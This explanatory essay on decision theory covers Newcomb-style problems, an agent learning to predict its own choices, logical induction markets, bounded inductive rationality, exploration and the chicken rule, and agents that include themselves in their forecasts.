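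Neal gives a simpler example, in which someone takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. Few people know whether theirs do until they add them up, but anyone else who has the number can add them up too. Death likewise foresees what a man will do if he follows Joyce's advice using pseudorandom numbers. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can predict everything it does by running it. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unsatisfactory to reply that such a program does not really follow causal decision theory because the theory requires its followers to be unpredictable.

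### Randomness that comes from deliberation

Neal thinks causal decision theory gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem, once one specifies how the predictor works. A moderately accurate predictor could use statistics about groups of people, such as how often philosophy graduate students take both boxes, and someone facing that predictor should take both. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the person cannot tell whether they are the real participant or the simulated one. Taking one box might then cause the predictor to fill it, so a causal decision theorist takes one box.

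Randomizing can help slightly if the simulations are imperfect. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice, and that the real participant and each simulated one independently take one box with probability p. A majority of the simulations take one box with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, so the real participant's expected payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p) dollars. This is highest when p is about 99.98%, where it exceeds the $1,000,000 from always taking one box by about eight cents. A single simulation that takes both boxes does not change the majority, so the participant can occasionally take the extra $1,000 with little risk to the million.

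Neal also analyzes "Newcomb insurance", a variant of Newcomb's problem from Ahmed's work in which the participant makes a sequence of decisions. He argues that this variant, unlike the standard problem, would require fantastic technology such as thought simulation. With thought simulation, a causal theorist's decision may be unstable, but Neal argues that there are reasonable ways to resolve the instability that lead to a sensible choice.

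Neal thinks that causal reasoning in this problem sometimes inevitably leads to mental randomization. Trying to reach a decision could itself make the outcome effectively random from the participant's point of view, even if the participant has no coin and never decides to randomize. Schwarz's undecided buyer relies on something similar when he leaves his choice open. But Neal allows that a predictor who can simulate thoughts accurately enough might also predict the result of mental randomization. In the Adversarial Offer, that would let the seller leave empty the box the buyer will choose.

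## A reasoner that learns to predict its own decisions

The house painter lost $900 on prepaid contracts because it kept predicting a 90% chance that it would paint the next day, no matter how often it failed to. An agent that learned from those failures would lose less. How much less depends on how quickly its forecasts improve and whether it also uses those forecasts to decide what to do.

### Learning from failed forecasts

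Suppose the painter assumes that it has the same chance of painting every day, and at first treats every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n days without painting, the probability that it will paint tomorrow is then 1/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. The painter pays $5 for the first contract that returns $10 if it paints the next day, $3.33 for the second and about 10 cents for the hundredth. If it never paints, it loses about $42 over 100 days.

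The daily loss shrinks towards zero, but the total grows without limit, reaching about $65 after 1,000 days and $134 after a million. The total also depends on the starting forecast. A painter that began as if it had painted on nine of the previous ten days would put the probability at 9/(n + 10) after n failures, and would lose about $220 in the first 100 days.

The total loss has no limit because the painter assigns zero probability to its procedure always outputting "wait". Suppose it instead starts by giving that possibility 10% and divides the other 90% as before. After n failures, its probability of painting tomorrow is 9/((n + 2)(n + 10)), and its total loss never exceeds about $20.58, however many contracts it buys.

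More generally, if the painter follows the rules of probability and starts by giving "never" a weight of w, it can lose at most 10 × ln(1/w) dollars. Each time it gives painting a probability of p and then fails to paint, the weight of "never" is multiplied by 1/(1 − p), but it can't exceed 1. Even a starting weight of 1% limits the total loss to about $46.

The same learning can also lead the painter to paint the house. After 18 days of waiting, this painter gives a weight of 19/28, about 68%, to "never", the possibility that its procedure will always output "wait". Waiting is worth nothing in that case and less than $3,000 otherwise, so its expected value is less than $965. Painting today is worth $1,000, so the painter paints by then at the latest. It has spent less than $17 on contracts, and the last one pays $10.

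But the painter paints only because it has become fairly sure that it never will. If the job recurred, it would be more confident of painting later and might start putting the work off again. A rule of doing the same thing every day can defeat itself in much the same way once the agent foresees that it will follow the rule.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a standard for forecasts made under logical uncertainty. They consider the usual Dutch book test too strict for a reasoner with limited computing power, because a bookmaker can beat such a reasoner just by knowing a logical fact it has not worked out. Their standard limits how much the bookmaker can calculate.

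The reasoner's probabilities serve as prices. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at its current prices. A slow process proves one theorem after another as trading continues. A trader is a strategy for placing orders each day based on the prices so far. It is efficient if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

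Each day, a trader's holdings have a possible value in each case that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 and then gains 50 cents a day forever, so the reasoner fails the test.

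A trader could sell the painter one prepaid contract a day. Each contract settles the next day, so the trader never has more than one outstanding or risks more than $10. If the painter never paints, the trader keeps every payment, so the criterion requires the payments to have a finite total. Forecasts of 1/(n + 2) fail this test even though they approach the truth, while the forecasts of the painter that gave "never" a weight of 10% pass. The trader doesn't have to know that the painter will never paint, because the criterion covers every efficient strategy, including those that succeed by luck.

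This argument depends on the contracts settling promptly. If each day's verdict took longer to work out than the last, the trader would have more and more contracts outstanding, and its risk would grow. To avoid this, it could wait for one contract to settle before selling the next. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader of this kind to prove that if a program can efficiently list infinitely many claims that the axioms refute, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches zero. The painter's price for "my procedure will say paint" would therefore approach zero even if the proofs lagged ever further behind, although the painter's total loss might no longer be finite.

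If the verdicts looked random to any reasoner with the same computing time, the price would approach the fraction of verdicts that were "paint". Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of distant digits of pi, where the price of "this digit is a 7" should approach 10 cents. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using such prices when one program has to decide how to treat another before it can prove what the other will do.

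The forecasts can also refer to themselves. Suppose the painter will paint tomorrow if and only if today's price for "the painter paints tomorrow" is below 50 cents. Like Askell's rebel, Bob, the painter will prove any definite forecast wrong. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was not, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm looks for such prices each day and gradually takes more traders into account.

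### Losses that the criterion allows

The criterion concerns only the long run. If the painter paid $9 a day for its first million days and nothing afterward, it would lose $9 million, but the trader's gain would still be bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their guarantees come with "poor convergence bounds" and call their algorithm impractical. The criterion may give no protection to an agent that will live for 100 days.

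The "someday" ticket, a share in "the painter paints someday", causes a different problem. If the painter will never paint but the axioms cannot prove it, the ticket's price stays above some fixed positive amount, and a pumper can sell one every day without ever paying out. This does not count as exploitation, because the axioms never rule out that the pumper will have to pay on every ticket he has sold, so his possible losses keep growing.

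We might want the reasoner to become certain, as days go by, that the painter will never paint. Garrabrant and colleagues list this kind of generalization among the properties people have wanted in a good reasoner. But no computable method can generalize this way for every such claim and also have logically consistent beliefs in the limit.

Even perfect prices would not tell the painter whether to paint. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions.

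### Learning which choices to make

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round the agent picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees the actual reward. The agent also has a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it.

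The agent must meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, it must have a good reason to reject any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate. To justify the rejection, the agent must repeatedly follow the hypothesis's recommendation, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

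Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to a simpler form of the Adversarial Offer. The safe option always pays 0.5. The other option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise, so an agent that takes it always gets nothing. Like the buyer in the original offer, a deterministic agent that knew its choice in advance would always prefer a different one.

Their learning agent avoids this problem. The hypothesis "take the safe option and get 0.5" always predicts its reward correctly, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. Its estimate is therefore at least 0.5 from some round onwards, and because it may not overestimate, its average reward must be at least 0.5 too. The other option yields no reward when taken, so the agent must take the safe one in almost every round. It never has to work out what it would have received from the option it refused.

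The agent can hold an auction to decide which hypothesis to follow. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the balance in its account. The agent follows the highest bidder, deducts the bid from that hypothesis's account, and adds the reward actually received. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money. To give it further chances, the agent also pays every hypothesis a small allowance, such as 1/(ni²) to hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, but the total paid to all hypotheses per round approaches zero.

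The promises also prevent an unfair comparison. Suppose the agent chooses a number from a list and gets that number as its reward. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number, and another often recommends a smaller one. If the agent tested the first hypothesis only on lists of small numbers and the second only on lists of larger ones, the worse hypothesis could have the higher average reward. Comparing the rewards each hypothesis earns with the rewards it promised avoids this problem. Choosing at random which hypothesis to test on each list, as in a clinical trial, would also make the comparison fair.

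Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, its average reward will be at least that much in the long run. They interpret this as protection against schemes for extracting money. The painter can guarantee that it loses nothing on a prepaid contract by refusing it, so its average daily loss must approach zero.

This protection allows slow losses that logical induction rules out. With forecasts of 1/(n + 2), the painter loses an average of 42 cents a day over 100 days and about 6.5 cents a day over 1,000. The average loss approaches zero, but the total grows without limit. The protection is stronger in another respect, because even a pumper who can calculate everything the agent will do cannot make a lasting average profit from an agent that has learned to refuse, while the logical induction criterion covers only traders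 with limited computing power.

The theory does not settle whether the painter should wait, because the agent learns to get the highest reward in the current round and ignores the effect on later rounds. The agent also needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it considers, because a hypothesis that could work out the agent's choice in advance could always recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never test that prediction, so it would have no good reason to reject the hypothesis.

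### Five dollars or ten

An agent that tests only the actions it already prefers may never discover that it is wrong about the others. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill. It estimates its payoff from taking each bill and takes the one with the higher estimate.

Garrabrant's 2017 post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that gets its estimates from a logical inductor, a reasoner whose estimates are set by traders betting in a market. One trader starts with most of the money and makes conditional bets, which are canceled if their condition is false. Suppose the agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and the trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 bill and nothing if it takes the $10 bill. These bets set the agent's estimates, so it takes the $5 bill. The trader's bet about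 the $5 bill was correct and its bet about the $10 bill is canceled, so it loses no money and can do the same thing the next day.

The agent can therefore go on taking $5 forever without violating the logical induction criterion, since it accurately forecasts both its own choices and what it will receive. The painter could be in the same position if it wrongly believed that painting would ruin the house. Its losses on prepaid contracts would not correct this belief, because the painter could learn the effect of painting only by doing it.

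In a discussion of *Decision Theory* (2018), by abramdemski and Garrabrant, a reader objected that a person would easily choose the $10 over the $5. Demski replied that someone who knows they will take the $10 may have equally absurd beliefs about taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to do it. Those beliefs are harmless because the person takes the better bill anyway, whereas an agent that knows it will take the $5 can lose money because of its absurd beliefs about the $10.

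Calculating the expected payoff given that the agent takes the $10 does not avoid the problem, because if the agent is certain not to take it, that condition has probability zero and the calculation is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, note that one could make the agent slightly uncertain about its choice, but they find this unsatisfactory. They imagine an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays damaged it, and would then pay to have itself reset. If the reset cost $8, taking the $10 would seem to be worth $2, and the agent would go on preferring the $5. That estimate would be right for the rare occasions when damage made the agent take the $10, but an undamaged agent that took it would keep the full $10.

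### Taking the other bill at random

If the agent explores, taking each bill with at least a small probability, the false bet about the $10 is no longer always canceled. If that probability is 1%, the agent takes the $10 on about one day in a hundred, and the trader loses money. Garrabrant says the agent then learns to take the $10 except when it is exploring. After that, exploring costs an average of 5 cents a day.

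The agent has to take the other bill, not just think that it might. A commenter suggested adding traders who would keep the price of each action above some minimum. Another replied that the misleading trader would still not lose money, because its conditional bet is canceled unless the agent takes the $10.

Exploration can be dangerous when mistakes are permanent. An agent with a 1% chance each day of trying an action that would destroy it has about a 63% chance of being destroyed within 100 days. In the 2018 discussion, Garrabrant considered an agent that almost never explores but can learn by simulating worlds in which its random draw came out differently. This works only if the rest of the world is not also learning from the simulations. Otherwise, someone might reward or punish the agent in one world for what it did in another.

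Garrabrant's more serious objection is that exploring an action may have different results from choosing it. Suppose that, besides the bill, the agent receives $100 times the probability that a predictor assigned to the agent taking the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent and cannot foresee when the agent will explore.

If the agent takes the $5 on 99% of days, it receives a bonus of $99 every day, so it gets $104 when it takes the $5 and $109 when it takes the $10 to explore. If it takes the $10 on 99% of days, the bonus is only $1, so it gets $11 when it takes the $10 and $6 when it takes the $5. In both cases it finds that the $10 pays $5 more, so it learns to take the $10. It then gets about $11 on most days, when it could have had $104.

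For the same reason, an agent that explores will learn to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. Its random defections do not affect what the opponent predicts, so defecting seems better. The opponent then learns to predict defection, and both do worse.

Not all causal theorists would call these results mistakes. The bonus does not depend on which bill the agent takes that day, so the random trials correctly measure what each choice causes. Garrabrant remarked in the later discussion that giving an agent a true source of randomness lets it follow causal decision theory. The trials mislead the agent only if it should also consider how its usual choice affects the prediction.

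The learning agent of Oesterheld and colleagues does not need to explore at random. If it estimates its reward at $5, the hypothesis that the other bill brings $10 will be tested and prove correct, so the agent must eventually follow it. But with the predictor's bonus, testing the $5 bill might bring only $6, because the predictor did not expect that choice. The guarantee about average rewards applies only if an option brings the hypothesized reward whenever the agent takes it, so it doesn't ensure that this agent will learn to collect $104.

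### A rule against being certain

An agent that reasons with proofs can also end up taking $5 when it could have taken $10. Suppose it found a proof that if it takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It would then take the $5, which would make both statements true. The second would be true because formal logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The agent's proof system can therefore prove that if these statements are provable, they are true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statements themselves. If the agent finds this proof first, it takes the $5.

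The "chicken rule" is designed to prevent this. If the agent ever proves that it will take one bill, it must take the other. A system that proves only true statements can then never prove which bill the agent will take. Nor can it prove that taking the $10 brings nothing, because the bill is worth $10 and such a proof would imply that the agent does not take it.

*Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a blog post by swordsintoploughshares, describes a version for agents that use probabilities. If the agent is more than, say, 99% sure that it will take one bill, it must take the other. An agent that always took the $10 would become more than 99% sure of it, and the rule would then make it take the $5. If its forecasts are accurate on average, they should settle at about 99%, with the agent taking the $5 on about one day in a hundred. This is much like exploring at random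 and has the same drawbacks.

The blogger thinks an agent needs some uncertainty about its own choice, but doubts that the rule provides the right kind. A deliberating agent is uncertain because it is still comparing its options. The rule instead makes the agent act against its own judgment whenever it becomes too confident about what it will choose.

The rule also depends on what the agent can deduce. Garrabrant points out that a system that searches for proofs haphazardly might fail to prove "I take the $5" but succeed in proving "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The agent would then not notice that the rule applied, and the argument based on Löb's theorem could still work.

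He makes a related point with an agent and its twin. They run the same code, and both get nothing if they take different bills. Suppose the agent ignores proofs about its own choice and assumes it always has some chance of choosing otherwise. It may still prove that its twin takes the $5, and conclude that taking the $10 would leave both with nothing.

A commenter on Garrabrant's 2017 post said one could solve this particular problem by making the logical inductor assign probability 1 to everything already proved and respect the basic rules of logic. The inductor could then use the fact that a $10 bill pays $10. But this would not help in the cases that most interest Garrabrant, where the agent cannot prove what each action will lead to and has to learn from experience.

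### An opponent that predicts the probability

Randomness protected the buyer from a seller who could not predict his coin toss, but an agent that learns from its random choices can still draw the wrong conclusion. Garrabrant gives the example of matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails and the agent wins if the choices match. The opponent can predict the agent's probability of choosing heads, but not its actual choice. The opponent chooses heads if that probability is below one half, and tails otherwise.

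Suppose the agent chooses heads 10% of the time. The opponent always chooses heads, so the agent wins every time it chooses heads and loses every time it chooses tails. It might conclude that it should always choose heads, but then the opponent would switch to tails and the agent would never win. If it chooses heads with probability p, it wins with probability p when p is below one half, and with probability 1 − p otherwise. It does best by tossing a fair coin, which wins half the time.

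The agent could learn this by treating each probability as a separate option and comparing how often it wins with each. Garrabrant agrees that this is the right way to view the game. But the agent first has to know that the opponent is responding to its probability. If it assumes that doubling its probability of heads always doubles its winnings, it will be right about going from 10% to 20% but wrong about going from 50% to 100%.

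Oesterheld and colleagues don't require agents to randomize, partly because of how the success of randomizing would be measured. A common measure is regret, the amount by which another option would have paid more. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses option A with probability p. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B always pays p/4 more than A. Always choosing A earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1. Always choosing B has no regret but earns only 0.25, so an agent that minimized regret would get the lowest reward available.

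They concede that artificial agents can almost always randomize in practice. But they think a theory of rational choice should not depend on this, since one can imagine agents with no independent source of randomness.

### A prediction about what one would have done

Garrabrant's 2017 post has another objection that random exploration does not address. Suppose the agent sees a random bit, 0 or 1, before choosing a bill. A much more powerful predictor doesn't know the bit but can work out what the agent would do in either case. When the bit is 1, the agent gets an extra $100 if the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0.

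The best policy is to take the $10 when the bit is 1 and the $5 when it is 0, which earns $57.50 on average. But when the bit is 0, the agent sees only that the $5 is worth less. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0, which it can no longer control. So it learns to always take the $10, and earns only $10. Before seeing the bit, it would pay up to $47.50 to bind itself to the better policy. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where players sometimes accept a loss on one hand so that their behavior does not reveal their cards on another.

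An agent that had not yet seen the bit could compare whole policies and choose the better one. It is difficult to do the same with a fact that the agent learns by calculating. Garrabrant says that a logical inductor has no fixed set of starting beliefs to go back to for this comparison, and in 2017 he did not know how to combine choosing between policies with logical uncertainty.

### Agents that include themselves in their forecasts

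*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else that happens. Such an agent can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Garrabrant's exploring agent, by contrast, learns to defect against an imitator because its random defections give it no evidence about the imitator's prediction.

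If the possibilities the agent considers include the true one, its forecasts approach the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents eventually play close to the best response to their own beliefs. They also construct a set of possibilities broad enough to include every computable world and the agents themselves. The construction uses reflective oracles, the same imaginary devices that allowed a row of agents to leave a button unpressed forever.

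An agent can accurately forecast what happens and still hold a false belief about an action it never takes. The agent that always takes the $5 correctly forecasts its own choice and payoff, and its choice is the best one given its beliefs.

Levine describes another use of randomness, in programs that predict each other by running each other's code. If each program always ran the other before acting, neither would ever finish. If each has a small chance of acting without running the other, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1. This randomness lets the programs reach a forecast they can act on, whereas exploration tests what happens when an agent acts against its forecast.
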